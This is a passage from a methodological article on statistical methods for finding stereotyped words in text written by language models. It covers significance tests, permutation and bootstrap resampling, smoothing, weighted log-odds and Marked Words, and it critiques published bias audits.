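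To find out how often this happens, they split 400 of the texts at random into two sets of 200, tested 3,302 words for differences between the sets, and repeated the process 500 times. Because the splits were random, a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time, below 0.1 about 10% of the time, and so on. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, and the log-likelihood ratio test failed for 65%. Three tests that treat each text as a unit failed for only 3.6% to 4.8% of the words, and those words were all infrequent and unevenly spread.

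Lijffijt and colleagues repeated the experiment but distributed individual words between the two sets instead of keeping texts whole. The chi-squared test did not give overconfident results for any word, and the log-likelihood ratio test did so for only 3.9%. The repetition of words within texts had therefore caused most of the errors.

A stricter threshold cannot fix this, because the size of the error differs from word to word. If a word always appears four times in each story that contains it, its count represents about a quarter as many independent observations as the formula assumes, so the standard error should be twice as large. A word that never repeats within a story needs no adjustment.

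### Counting stories instead of words

The simplest solution is to count the stories that contain a word at least once. In the example above, "dragon" appears in one of 50 stories for each sex, so the ratio is 1.

Counting stories also makes it easy to work out how many an auditor needs. Suppose a word appears in only a few stories, all of them about one group. The table gives the probability of this happening by chance if there are 50 stories about each group and the model treats the groups alike.

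| Stories containing the word | Probability that all are about a given group, two groups | Probability that all are about a given group, seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.0028 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.00037 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.0000065 |

A word that appears in three stories about lesbians and no others could easily be a coincidence when many words are tested. With seven groups, the probability that a word found in exactly three stories falls only in that group's stories by chance is 0.0028. If 2,000 words each appear in exactly three stories, chance alone should give each group about five or six words of its own, enough to fill a top-five list. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 2,000 words, a word found only in one group's stories would have to appear in at least six of them. With only two groups, it would have to appear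 in 14.

Because the method counts stories, a story that calls its heroine "bisexual" ten times counts the same as one that does so once. The method also can't measure differences in how often stories use words such as "eyes" if nearly every story contains them. Longer stories are more likely to contain any given word, so the counts are misleading if a model writes longer stories about some groups than about others.

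### Resampling whole texts

Resampling keeps the word counts but treats each story as a unit. Mildenberger recommends a *permutation test*. In this test, the auditor calculates a word's ratio, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the stories and recalculates it. Each story stays whole, so all 12 uses of "dragon" change groups together. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that gave a ratio at least as high as the real one.

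Mildenberger compared the log-likelihood ratio test with a permutation test on 1,844 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament. The first test found that about 40% of the 193,170 different words were significantly more common in one decade than in another. He then shuffled the decade labels 100 times, so that any remaining differences were due to chance. In most of these shuffles, the log-likelihood ratio test flagged many more words than the 5% it should have, while the permutation test usually did not.

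The test needs a lot of computing. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is too large to meet a threshold of 0.000025. That would take at least 39,999 shuffles, and Mildenberger recommends millions. He suggests a short first run to rule out words with high p-values, then a longer run for the rest.

The permutation test also assumes that the texts are similar in type and length. Ostrow and Lopez's study would not meet this condition, because it mixes stories with short descriptions and the models refused some prompts more often for some groups. For mixed collections, Mildenberger suggests shuffling the labels within each type of text. In an audit, that would mean shuffling the labels only among responses to the same prompt.

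A *bootstrap* can instead estimate how much a ratio would vary from one batch of stories to the next. From the 50 stories about men, the auditor draws 50 at random, replacing each one after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor does the same for the other group, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval. The one story about a man and a dragon would be missing from about 36% of the draws. Those draws would give a ratio of zero or no ratio at all, so the interval would be extremely wide.

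The bootstrap was one of the two best tests in the random-split experiment, and the best for words that occurred 20 to 50 times. But Lijffijt and colleagues limit their advice to collections with at least 100 texts on each side. They caution that in smaller collections, treating each text as one observation may hide many real patterns. An audit with 25 or 50 texts per group is below that limit, so a word that fails the test may still be associated with the group.

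In *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, Koplenig objects to classical significance tests in linguistics because collections of text do not meet the tests' assumption of randomness. This objection has less force for text from language models, because the software draws each response at random. However, the responses are a random sample only of what the model writes for the prompts used. Running five prompts 100 times each gives precise results for those five, but different wording might produce different stories, and the only way to find out is to use more prompts.

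### Smoothing, minimum counts and categories

Researchers often deal with rare words by smoothing, which removes infinite ratios. Mildenberger suggests adding 1 to each count but notes that other amounts are possible. The choice can decide which word comes first, as this example with two texts of equal length shows:

| Uses in the two texts | Ratio after adding 0.01 | Ratio after adding 1 | Ratio after adding 10 |
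|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 101 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 12 and 0 | 1,201 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 300 and 100 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.82 |

Adding 0.01 to each count leaves a word with a single use far above one with 300 uses. Adding 1 ranks the 300-use word above the single-use word, but a word used 12 times in one story still comes first. Adding 10 puts the 300-use word first, but it would also push down a rare word that appeared in 12 different stories, because smoothing doesn't account for how many stories a word appears in.

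Adding the same amount to counts from texts of different lengths also distorts the ratio. Suppose a word occurs once in a group text of 10,000 words and six times in a rest baseline of 60,000 words. The rates are equal, so the ratio should be 1, but after adding 1 to both counts it is about 1.7. The auditor can avoid this by adding amounts in proportion to the lengths of the texts, in this case 1 and 6. The weighted scores in the next section also add a different amount for each word.

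A minimum count is easier to explain than smoothing, and it removes the worst ties. But a minimum of 10 uses would still let through a word used 12 times in one story, so a minimum number of stories is better. The auditor should apply the minimum to all the groups combined. Requiring a word to occur in every group's text would remove any word the model uses for only one group, which could be the most stereotyped word. A minimum can also hide rare but serious language, so the discarded words are worth reading.

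Pooling words into lexicon categories increases the counts, which is why Wan and colleagues used categories for their 120 short-prompt letters. If ten related words each occur three times in one text and once in another, no single word is informative, but together they have counts of 30 and 10, which give an interval of 1.5 to 6.1 for the odds ratio.

In a later version of their paper, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), Valentini and colleagues report that "nurture" had a significant gender association in Wikipedia but its rarer synonym "nourish" did not. From "nourish" alone, they could not have told whether the word had no bias or the data was too limited to show it. They recommend including all the relevant synonyms and forms of a word.

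A category depends on the researcher's expectations and can also hide differences between its words. If "gentle" leans towards women and "generous" leans equally towards men, a category containing both may have an odds ratio near 1.

If an audit of a language model has too little text, the best remedy is usually to run the same prompts again and generate more stories. Many short stories are more useful than a few long ones, because each new story is a separate piece of evidence. The auditor should set the number of stories in advance, since stopping as soon as a word becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

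### An unreported cutoff

"Kindness" is in GPT's top five for three groups, ahead of any word that appears in only one group's stories, so Ostrow and Lopez probably used a minimum count or a similar filter that they do not report.

The other two models' lists support the same conclusion. "Love" is in two of Gemini's lists and two of LLaMA's, so if the groups had equal shares of the text, at least one of the word's pooled odds ratios for each model is 3.5 or less.

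A minimum of two or three uses might not have been enough, because it would have kept any word that a single story repeated several times. The researchers may have set a much higher minimum, or their program may have skipped any word that required division by zero. A high minimum removes rare words, while skipping zeros removes every word missing from the comparison text, so the study could have missed a word that a model used often for lesbians and never for anyone else. Readers could check this if the researchers published each word's count for every group and the number of stories that contained it.

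## Do weighted log-odds scores give better word lists?

Weighted log-odds scores usually give more sensible lists than plain ratios because they account for how much evidence there is for each word. A word used six times can no longer outrank one used hundreds of times just by chance. But the scores are biased towards common words, and the size of this bias depends on a setting that some studies don't report.

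### A test on Senate speeches

The method comes from political science. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. Readers already know how the two parties talk about abortion, so they can tell a good word list from a bad one. The paper counts word stems, so "babi" covers both "baby" and "babies".

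The first method subtracted one party's rate of use for each word from the other's. This put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because a small percentage fluctuation in a very common word produces a bigger difference than a large percentage change in a rarer one.

Odds ratios produced the opposite problem. The odds of a Republican using "babi" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. Words that only one party used had infinite ratios, including "bankruptci" and "church" for Democrats and "infant" and "Chines" for Republicans. When the researchers dropped these words, others such as "abroad" and "cell" took their place, and adding 0.5 to every count still ranked obscure words at the top. "Bankruptci" was linked to abortion, since a Democratic senator wanted to stop clinic protesters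 from using bankruptcy to avoid fines, but few people would call it one of the main words in the debate.

Monroe and colleagues argue that two popular fixes only replace the unwanted words with similar ones. A stop-word list removes "the" and "to", but it also removes "her", which matters in an argument about women's rights. It then pushes up the next most frequent words, such as "Senate". A minimum count fills the list with words just above the cutoff. Their example of this is a list of baby names typical of highly educated parents, from a book by Levitt and Dubner. A name needed at least 10 uses to qualify, and the top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, probably had only a few more.

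### How the score works

The score starts with smoothing, but the amount added to a word's counts, called a *pseudo-count*, can differ from word to word. Together, the pseudo-counts form a *prior*, which represents what the auditor expects before looking at the data. This one is a *Dirichlet prior*, named after a probability distribution over a whole set of word probabilities.

Suppose a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of one text and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the other. Write α for the word's pseudo-count and α₀ for the total of all words' pseudo-counts. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

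log [ (y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) ] − log [ (y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α) ]

This is the ordinary log-odds ratio, calculated from the enlarged counts. The pseudo-counts pull it towards zero, an effect called *shrinkage*. Its variance is approximately

1 / (y₁ + α) + 1 / (y₂ + α)

The square root of the variance is the standard error from the previous section, with the pseudo-counts included and the two negligible terms left out. Dividing the log-odds ratio by this standard error gives the z-score. If the model treats the two groups alike and each use of a word is independent, a z-score will be below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time.

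A prior with very small pseudo-counts, such as 0.01 for every word, is *uninformative* and hardly affects the ratio. Even with this prior, dividing by the standard error improved the Senate lists. The Republican words were now about the baby and the details of the procedure, and the Democratic words were about the woman and her right to choose. However, "the", "of", "be", "not" and "my" still ranked too high.

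Monroe and colleagues then used an *informative* prior, which gives each word pseudo-counts in proportion to its frequency in some background text, in this case Senate speech on all topics. They set the pseudo-counts to total 500 words per party per day, roughly what each party said about an average topic. With this prior, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top 20, and "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" came in. Fewer words passed the 1.96 threshold.

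An invented example shows both effects. Each text has 10,000 words, and the prior columns give the total pseudo-counts added to each text.

| Word | Uses in the two texts | Uses per 10,000 words of background | Odds ratio | z, no prior | z, prior of 10,000 | z, prior of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 6 and 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| gentle | 60 and 25 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
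| the | 600 and 500 | 500 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

"Lantern" ranks first by odds ratio and last by z-score. Without a prior, the z-score for "the" is just below that for "gentle". A prior of 10,000 words adds 500 uses of "the" to each text but only 5 of "gentle", so the score for "the" falls much further. With the larger prior, only "gentle" has a z-score above 1.96.

The choice of background text matters as much as its size. Suppose the auditor uses the combined word counts of the same two texts as the prior's pseudo-counts. "Gentle" is common in these texts, so it gets 85 pseudo-counts, and the three z-scores become 2.2 for "gentle", 1.8 for "the" and 1.1 for "lantern". All three shrink by a similar factor and stay in the same order, so a prior made from the texts under study works mainly as a stricter threshold. To push "the" down relative to "gentle", the auditor needs background text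 in which "gentle" is less common, such as the model's writing on other subjects.

Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, which sets the difference to exactly zero for words whose partisanship is unclear. It gives a short list but takes much more computing. They checked it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no partisan difference, and it picked out only a handful of words, all with very small differences. An audit could run a similar check using the random splits that Lijffijt and colleagues used.

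The researchers compared the Senate lists by eye, so the improvement is a matter of judgment. For a different task, finding the phrases that best describe a document, *Replication of the Keyword Extraction part of the paper* (2019) reports that a weighted log-odds ratio outperformed the other measures based on word frequency. That supports using the score to identify what a text is about. No study appears to have tested whether people consider the top words by z-score more stereotyped than the top words by ratio.

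### One group against many

The Senate example compares two parties, but the method also works for more groups. Monroe and colleagues' first formula compares a word's odds in one group with its odds in all the groups combined. They used it to find the words that set each state's senators apart on public lands and water. Michigan's words concerned invasive species, and Alabama's concerned hunting. Ostrow and Lopez could have scored words for their seven groups in the same way, without comparing groups in pairs or dropping words that only one group had.

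The overlap between the group text and the pool causes a problem when there are few groups, as it did for the confidence intervals in the previous section. Monroe and colleagues leave this overlap out of their variance formula because, they argue, its effect will usually be close to zero. That is reasonable for 50 states, but for modest differences it makes the z-score about 13% too low with seven equal groups and about 42% too low with two. The error is cautious, but it can keep real differences off the list.

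The solution is again to use the rest baseline. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) does this with 145,090 texts by several language models, comparing the two-word phrases in each model's texts with those in all the other models' texts. "Beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" stood out for GLM-4-32B, which fits its gushing style. "Merkle root", a term from cryptography, stood out for gpt-oss-20b, partly because of the topics it wrote about.

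### Marked Words

Cheng and colleagues adapted the score to look for stereotypes in text written by language models, and called the result Marked Words. The name refers to *markedness*, the idea in linguistics that one category is the unspoken default and the others need a label. For example, American texts often mention a person's race only if the person is not White. The researchers took White people and men as the defaults because earlier studies had found that they are the defaults in web text, which the models learn from.

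The 2,700 descriptions, called *personas*, came from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model answered six such prompts 15 times for each of the 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. A word went on a group's list if its z-score against the default group was above 1.96. The prior came from the other texts in the dataset.

For a combination such as Black women, a word had to pass this test twice, against the White personas and against the personas of men. The resulting lists included "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. A sentiment-scoring program rated none of the words in the main lists as negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can still stereotype people, and that constantly describing Black women as resilient makes their hardships seem normal.

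The models' stories, 30 for each combination, showed a similar contrast. Apart from group labels, only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" stood out for the default groups. Words about martial arts stood out for Asian characters, and "determined" and "dreams" stood out for marginalized groups, especially women of color.

The study also gives a good reason to search openly instead of counting words from a fixed list. GPT-3.5's White personas scored higher than its Black personas on a count of words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people. The models used none of the list's insults, only its favourable words, such as "tall" and "athletic", which were also common in descriptions of White people. The open search found "resilient", which the count had missed.

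However, the rule for combinations can't separate what a model associates with Asian women from what it associates with women in general. "Her" is on the lists for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latina women. It passes the test against men because it refers to women, and it passes the test against White people because the White personas include men and nonbinary people. An auditor could separate the two kinds of association by comparing Asian women with White women and with Asian men.

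Two other ways of ranking words, one of them a classifier, gave many of the same top words, which suggests that the lists do not depend heavily on the formula. But all three methods used the same personas, so any quirks in that sample could affect all three lists. *StereoTales* notes that the Marked Words study covered only English and two OpenAI models, and had no human evaluation.

### A dominant group or all groups as the baseline?

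Marked Words uses one dominant group as the baseline, whereas Ostrow and Lopez used the groups combined. The z-score works with either baseline, but it measures a different comparison in each case.

Using a dominant group as the baseline avoids the muting of shared associations described earlier. Comparing other groups with White men also directly tests whether a model treats White men as ordinary people and everyone else as a special case.

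The drawback is that every list then depends on the same baseline text. "Dark" is among the top words for Asian, Middle Eastern and Latine personas, while the words for White personas include "pale", "fair" and "light". "Dark" may therefore reflect how pale the White characters are as much as anything the model associates with the other three groups. A chance oddity in the baseline would affect every list in the same way and could look like a pattern found independently in three groups.

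Comparing against one group instead of six also makes the score less precise, because the baseline is smaller. If a word occurs 20 times in each of seven equal texts, its log-odds ratio has a standard error of 0.32 against a single group and 0.24 against the other six combined. The single-group comparison therefore needs about 70% more text to be equally precise.

Naming the dominant group can also change what a model writes. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models write feedback on school essays, with and without a note describing the student. Without the note, about 1.0% of the words in the feedback were among the 20 most typical of feedback to Black students. Calling the student Black raised that share by 1.9 percentage points, and calling the student White raised it by 0.4. Using feedback to White students as the baseline would therefore hide about a fifth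 of the effect of calling a student Black. The gap between the two increases is probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the 20 words from the same feedback. Still, both labels raised the share, which is a problem for Marked Words because its supposedly unmarked personas came from prompts that named the person as White.

The dominant group also varies by place and subject. White is a sensible default for American English, but not for a model writing in Arabic about people in Cairo. A study like Ostrow and Lopez's would need at least two defaults, men for gender and heterosexuals for sexuality. For seven groups, it makes sense to rank words against the rest baseline, then rank them again against the relevant default to recover the shared associations.

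### Recent uses and their priors

Tan and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 and a small Llama 3.1) comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students. Each model commented on the same essays under every description, so differences in the feedback could not come from the students' writing. For each model, a word counted as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96 or below −1.96 and it occurred at least 30 times. The final lists contain only words that met both criteria for more than one model.

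The models gave students described as female more personal and emotional feedback, with words such as "love", "empathy" and "we". One comment began "I love your confidence". Feedback to male students used "specific", "explain" and "data" more often. Feedback to Hispanic students used "English", "vocabulary" and "family" more often, and White students got more comments about evidence and claims.

The lists for identity were less stable than those for achievement and learning needs. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, the top words for identity overlapped by only 24% to 38%, compared with 63% to 72% for the other attributes. Many of the words that differed were near-synonyms, so the themes may be more stable than the word lists.

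Their prior came from the combined word counts of the two sets of feedback in each comparison. They do not give its total size, which can greatly change the scores. If they used the counts unchanged, the prior contained twice as many words as either set. Most z-scores would then be about 42% lower than without a prior, and the 1.96 threshold would be as strict as a threshold of about 3.4 without one. If they scaled the counts down to a few words, the prior would have had almost no effect. In both cases, a prior built from the texts under study would have done little to lower the ranking of common words. The researchers removed stop words by hand.

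The prior in the persona study raises the same question. If Cheng and colleagues compared Asian with White personas and used the unscaled counts from the other three ethnic groups as the prior, it would contain about three times as many words as either text. It would also bring back a little of the muting that their baseline avoids. A word such as "heritage", which is common in the other groups' personas, would receive more pseudo-counts than a word found mainly in the Asian personas, so its score would shrink more.

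Common words remain in those lists, as one would expect from a prior based on similar texts. They include "the" for Middle Eastern people and "a" for men. The list for White people includes "or", "could" and "be", but these may be informative. The longer version also has "might", "can" and "vary", which suggests that GPT-4 described White people as a varied group whose eyes could be blue or green.

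Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) used a much weaker prior in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products to people from the same 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, and collected 15 responses for each. "Lotion" and "conditioner" stood out for Black people, "tea" and "rice" for Asian people, and "electric" and "shaver" for men. No word passed the threshold for Latino people or for women.

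Their pseudo-count for each word is its share of the combined text, so the pseudo-counts add up to 1 and provide almost no shrinkage. They can also give a low z-score to a word that is missing from one text, even if it is fairly frequent in the other. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of the combined text and occurs 14 times for one group and never for the other. Its pseudo-count is 0.001, which gives a log-odds ratio of about 9.5 but a standard error of about 32, so the z-score is only 0.3.

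Xu and colleagues also describe adding 0.5 to each count, which would raise this z-score to about 2.3. Whether such a word is "significant" depends almost entirely on the 0.5. Their worked example includes the 0.5 when calculating the variance but not when calculating the log-odds ratio. It also gives the text for Asian women as 25 words when the counts add up to 28, and the log-odds ratio for "rice" changes from 3.774 to 3.422 between steps. With the counts they list and the prior they define, the z-score for "rice" is 2.03 instead of 2.28.

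Most of the published scores are also weak. Of the 29 words listed for ethnic groups, 25 have z-scores between 1.96 and 3, and the study reports no correction for testing many words. The discussion of gender also contradicts the results table. It reports six words for women, including "headphones" and "smartwatch", and none for men, but the table lists eight words for men and none for women. The six words match those listed for White people, so this is probably a copying error. The study is weak evidence for any single association, though some may well be real.

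At the other extreme, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) sets each word's pseudo-count equal to its full count in all texts outside the category under study. With seven groups of equal size, a word three times as common in one group as in the rest would have a smoothed ratio of only about 1.3. This prior would make strong associations look weak in an audit, but it matters less in that paper, where the scores only determine which words appear in a word cloud and how large they are.

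An auditor should therefore report the prior's source and its total pseudo-count, and check whether halving or doubling that total changes the top words.

### Large samples and common words

A z-score combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it, so it grows as the auditor collects more text. The table shows the three invented words again, without a prior, when each text is ten times as long, with the same word rates. The last two columns show the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio.

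| Word | Odds ratio | z, 10,000 words each | z, 100,000 words each | Lower limit, 10,000 words | Lower limit, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 6.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| gentle | 2.4 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| the | 1.2 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The longer texts give good evidence that "lantern" is at least three times as common in one text as in the other, but its z-score is about half that of "the", whose frequency differs by only a fifth. A z-score of 10 therefore does not necessarily mean a stronger association than a score of 5, and scores from studies of different sizes are not comparable.

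In the feedback study, Tan and colleagues found that about 90% of the top 20 words were significant with 300 essays and 100% with 600, and took this as a sign that they had enough data. But more text makes even trivial differences significant, so the percentage would rise anyway. They also found that the themes in the lists stopped changing after 300 essays, which is better evidence.

The number of significant words is a flawed measure of bias for the same reason. If a model writes longer answers for one group, more of that group's words will pass the threshold even if its associations are no stronger. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) counted Marked Words in self-descriptions that five open models wrote for 15 groups, and found more for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas. They caution that not every marked word reflects a stereotype.

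*Measuring Keyness* proposes ranking words by whichever end of their confidence interval is closer to no difference, and scoring a word zero if its interval includes no difference. In the table, this ranks "gentle" first for the shorter texts and "lantern" first for the longer ones, and "the" never scores far above 1. The full method also widens the intervals to allow for the number of words tested. The paper recommends counting documents instead of words where possible, so that a word repeated within a story counts only once.

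The z-score does not account for that repetition, because its variance formula treats every use of a word as independent. In the product study, "air" and "purifier" both score 3.021, almost certainly because they come from one product, the air purifier. A reader who counts them as two findings counts the same evidence twice. A prior can't correct this, because it depends on how often a word occurs, not on how many responses contain it.

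Some recent studies have added safeguards. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its word scores and reports only the words that remain significant. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates a z-score for each word in two datasets and ranks words by the lower of the two, so a word can't reach the top because of one dataset alone. An audit of stereotypes could do the same with two sets of prompts, which would lower the rank of a word like "dragon" if it came from a single story.

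## When is a distinctive word evidence of a stereotype?

Treating a distinctive word as evidence of a stereotype involves three claims: the word is more frequent in the group's text than in the baseline, the model would still favour it for the group if the prompts were different, and the link between the word and the group is a stereotype that could do harm. An odds ratio supports only the claim about frequency, even with a confidence interval or a z-score. To support the other two, an auditor has to vary the prompts and look at how the text uses the word.

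### How the text uses the word

Word counts don't distinguish between a word's different meanings. In a GPT-4 persona from Cheng and colleagues, a Black woman describes her "rich, melanin-infused skin" and calls her hair a "crown". "Rich" and "crown" are both on the list for Black people, and someone who saw only the list might think of money and royalty. "Black" is on the list for Asian people, presumably because of hair colour, since "jetblack" is there too.

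A count also ignores negation. One of GPT-4's nonbinary characters says "I am neither a man nor a woman", which adds one use each of "man" and "woman" to the text about nonbinary people. "Male", "masculine", "female" and "feminine" are all on the list for nonbinary people, but the list can't show how many of those uses are denials.

The word may also express a character's view rather than the narrator's. In Gemini's story about Elara, the bisexual carpenter, the village elders call her "a deviant". The count for "deviant" would be the same if the narrator had used the word, although the narrator would then be endorsing the prejudice rather than depicting it.

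Some words are distinctive because English itself marks them for gender, like "actress" in the reference letters. "Beard", on GPT-4's list for men, is a harder case. Far more men than women have beards, so even a realistic set of descriptions would give the word a high ratio. To show that the model exaggerates, an auditor would have to compare the share of its male characters who have beards with the share of real men who do.

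"Hijab" raises the same problem. Cheng and colleagues object that the models conflate being Middle Eastern with being religious. A ratio of 20 could mean that 10% of the Middle Eastern women in the text wear a hijab and 0.5% of the White women do, or that 100% and 5% do. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the objection is much stronger in the second.

### Praise and anti-stereotypes

Favourable words can also stereotype a group. Cheng and colleagues argue this about "resilient", citing research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. That research is about an ideal in society, not the effects of reading text from language models, so it makes harm from such text plausible but doesn't measure it.

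Labelling such words as favourable can hide the problem. When Ostrow and Lopez asked for keywords about each group, the answers for minority groups included "courageous", "brave" and "resilient". They coded these words as competence, though they point out that the words also allude to past discrimination. A model that keeps referring to a group's hardships could therefore raise that group's competence score.

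Other words contradict stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" stood out only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced these words. They argue that the words still reinforce the stereotypes, because people usually mention what is noteworthy. Calling only women independent suggests that independence is unusual in a woman.

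The argument is reasonable, but it makes the charge of stereotyping hard to refute. If "dependent" and "independent" both count as evidence, almost any difference between the groups would count too. An auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance which words would express a stereotype and which would contradict it, then reporting the two kinds separately. Cheng and colleagues' own definition also helps. It would exclude "dragon" because it requires earlier research to have documented that people associate the trait with the group in a way that reinforces social hierarchies.

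### Reading, ratings and dictionaries

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the word's uses and record what it means, whom it describes and whether the sentence negates it. Suppose "rich" occurs 60 times in one text and 20 times in another of equal length, which gives a ratio of 3. If only 10 uses in each text are about money, the ratio for that meaning is 1.

Small samples give rough estimates. If 40 of 50 sampled uses describe the main character, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 67% to 89%. Readers may also see what they expect, and hiding group labels helps only a little because a description often reveals the group anyway.

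Ratings by other people make the result depend less on the auditor's judgment. A survey like Ostrow and Lopez's can establish that a stereotype exists in society, but not that a particular story expresses it. People rating single words can identify insults, but they will usually class "resilient" as praise, so it is better to have them rate whole passages.

Ratings also go out of date. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) uses four surveys in which Americans chose adjectives for African Americans. The top five in 1933 were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". In 2012 they were "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive". A model's word list could match one survey and not the other, so the auditor has to say which period's stereotypes the audit tests for.

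A validated dictionary, like the one Ostrow and Lopez used for warmth and competence, applies the same rule to every word, and its creators tested its categories against human judgments. But it covers only some of the vocabulary and classifies words without context. Ostrow and Lopez also repeated their comparison of human and model ratings using only the terms that a later review had found strongly valid, and the results changed little. This supports the survey half of their study but doesn't test their labels for words in the stories.

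### The same groups under different prompts

Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in the top words across six prompts. But all six named the group explicitly, so this is only weak evidence that the top words would be similar for prompts that identify a person in another way.

Lutz and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts. They identified the person by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), by a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), or by a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'"). They combined each of these with three formats: telling the model to be the person (direct), telling it to think of the person (third-person), and giving it earlier questions and answers to continue (interview). They used two wordings for each of the nine combinations and collected 100 responses per prompt from each model for each group.

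The table shows the average change in the number of Marked Words for a group, across self-descriptions and social media bios. The names column compares names with plain labels, and the interview column compares interviews with direct prompts.

| Model | Names | Interview | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | +1.0 |
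| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +1.8 |

These effects are large. The same analysis predicts about 32 Marked Words when Llama 3.3 describes itself as a Hispanic man in response to a direct prompt with a plain label, but about 6 when it does so in an interview with a name. A second wording of the prompt made little difference, so an auditor who only rephrases a prompt could wrongly conclude that the results are stable.

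Since not every marked word is a stereotype, Lutz and colleagues also counted descriptions that contained words from four stereotyped themes: resilience for Black people, heritage and culture for people who were not White, religion for Middle Eastern people, and gender identity for nonbinary people. Names and interviews each lowered the share of such descriptions for every theme and in all five models (p < 0.001).

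The size of that drop is less certain, because the researchers chose the words for each theme from the same descriptions in which they counted those words. Prompts with plain labels produced more Marked Words, so those prompts probably supplied more of the chosen words, which would exaggerate the drop. The themes themselves came from Cheng and colleagues' earlier work, which limits this problem.

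Names may also reduce stereotypes in the text partly because they hide the group. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one response described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A text about a Frenchman will contain few stereotypes of Black Americans, even if the model has learned them.

The interview result is more convincing on this point, because many of the interviews stated the person's race and gender. But Gemma often answered interviews as an AI instead of in the role, in some cases every time. The researchers removed those responses, and with less text, fewer words can reach significance. Llama 3.3 and the two OLMo models rarely dropped the role, and their counts of significant words fell too.

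Reading the responses also explains some odd entries. The Marked Words for Hispanic men include "mi", "la" and "que" because some models switched to Spanish, even though every prompt was in English. OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic people in another language after direct prompts with a plain label, and none after interviews with the same label. Lutz and colleagues see this switching as a form of the stereotype that Hispanic Americans are perpetual foreigners, so "que" may be evidence of a stereotype even though the word itself is not one.

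A word list from one style of prompt is therefore evidence about that style. Ostrow and Lopez's prompts all named the group, so their results apply best to users who ask for "a story about a bisexual character". They may not apply to a user who asks for a story about a carpenter and mentions an ex-husband and a girlfriend. Auditors should include the kinds of prompt that real users write, publish a separate word list for each, and treat words that recur across styles as better-supported associations.

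### Reading probabilities from the model

An auditor can also measure the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, without generating stories. Hofmann and colleagues did this with tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and in standard American English. In one of their two designs, they paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard English translations. They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

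For each adjective, the score is the average over all pairs of

log [ P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one, the pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. This is again the logarithm of a probability ratio, but it compares the word's probabilities at a single position in a sentence the researcher wrote.

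When the prompts mentioned race openly, the adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect differed, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Word ratios from stories about "a Black man" would probably have found only the favourable set. Using names as an indirect cue reduced stereotyping in Lutz and colleagues' study, but using dialect as one brought out harsher associations here. Auditors therefore can't assume that indirect prompts are safer.

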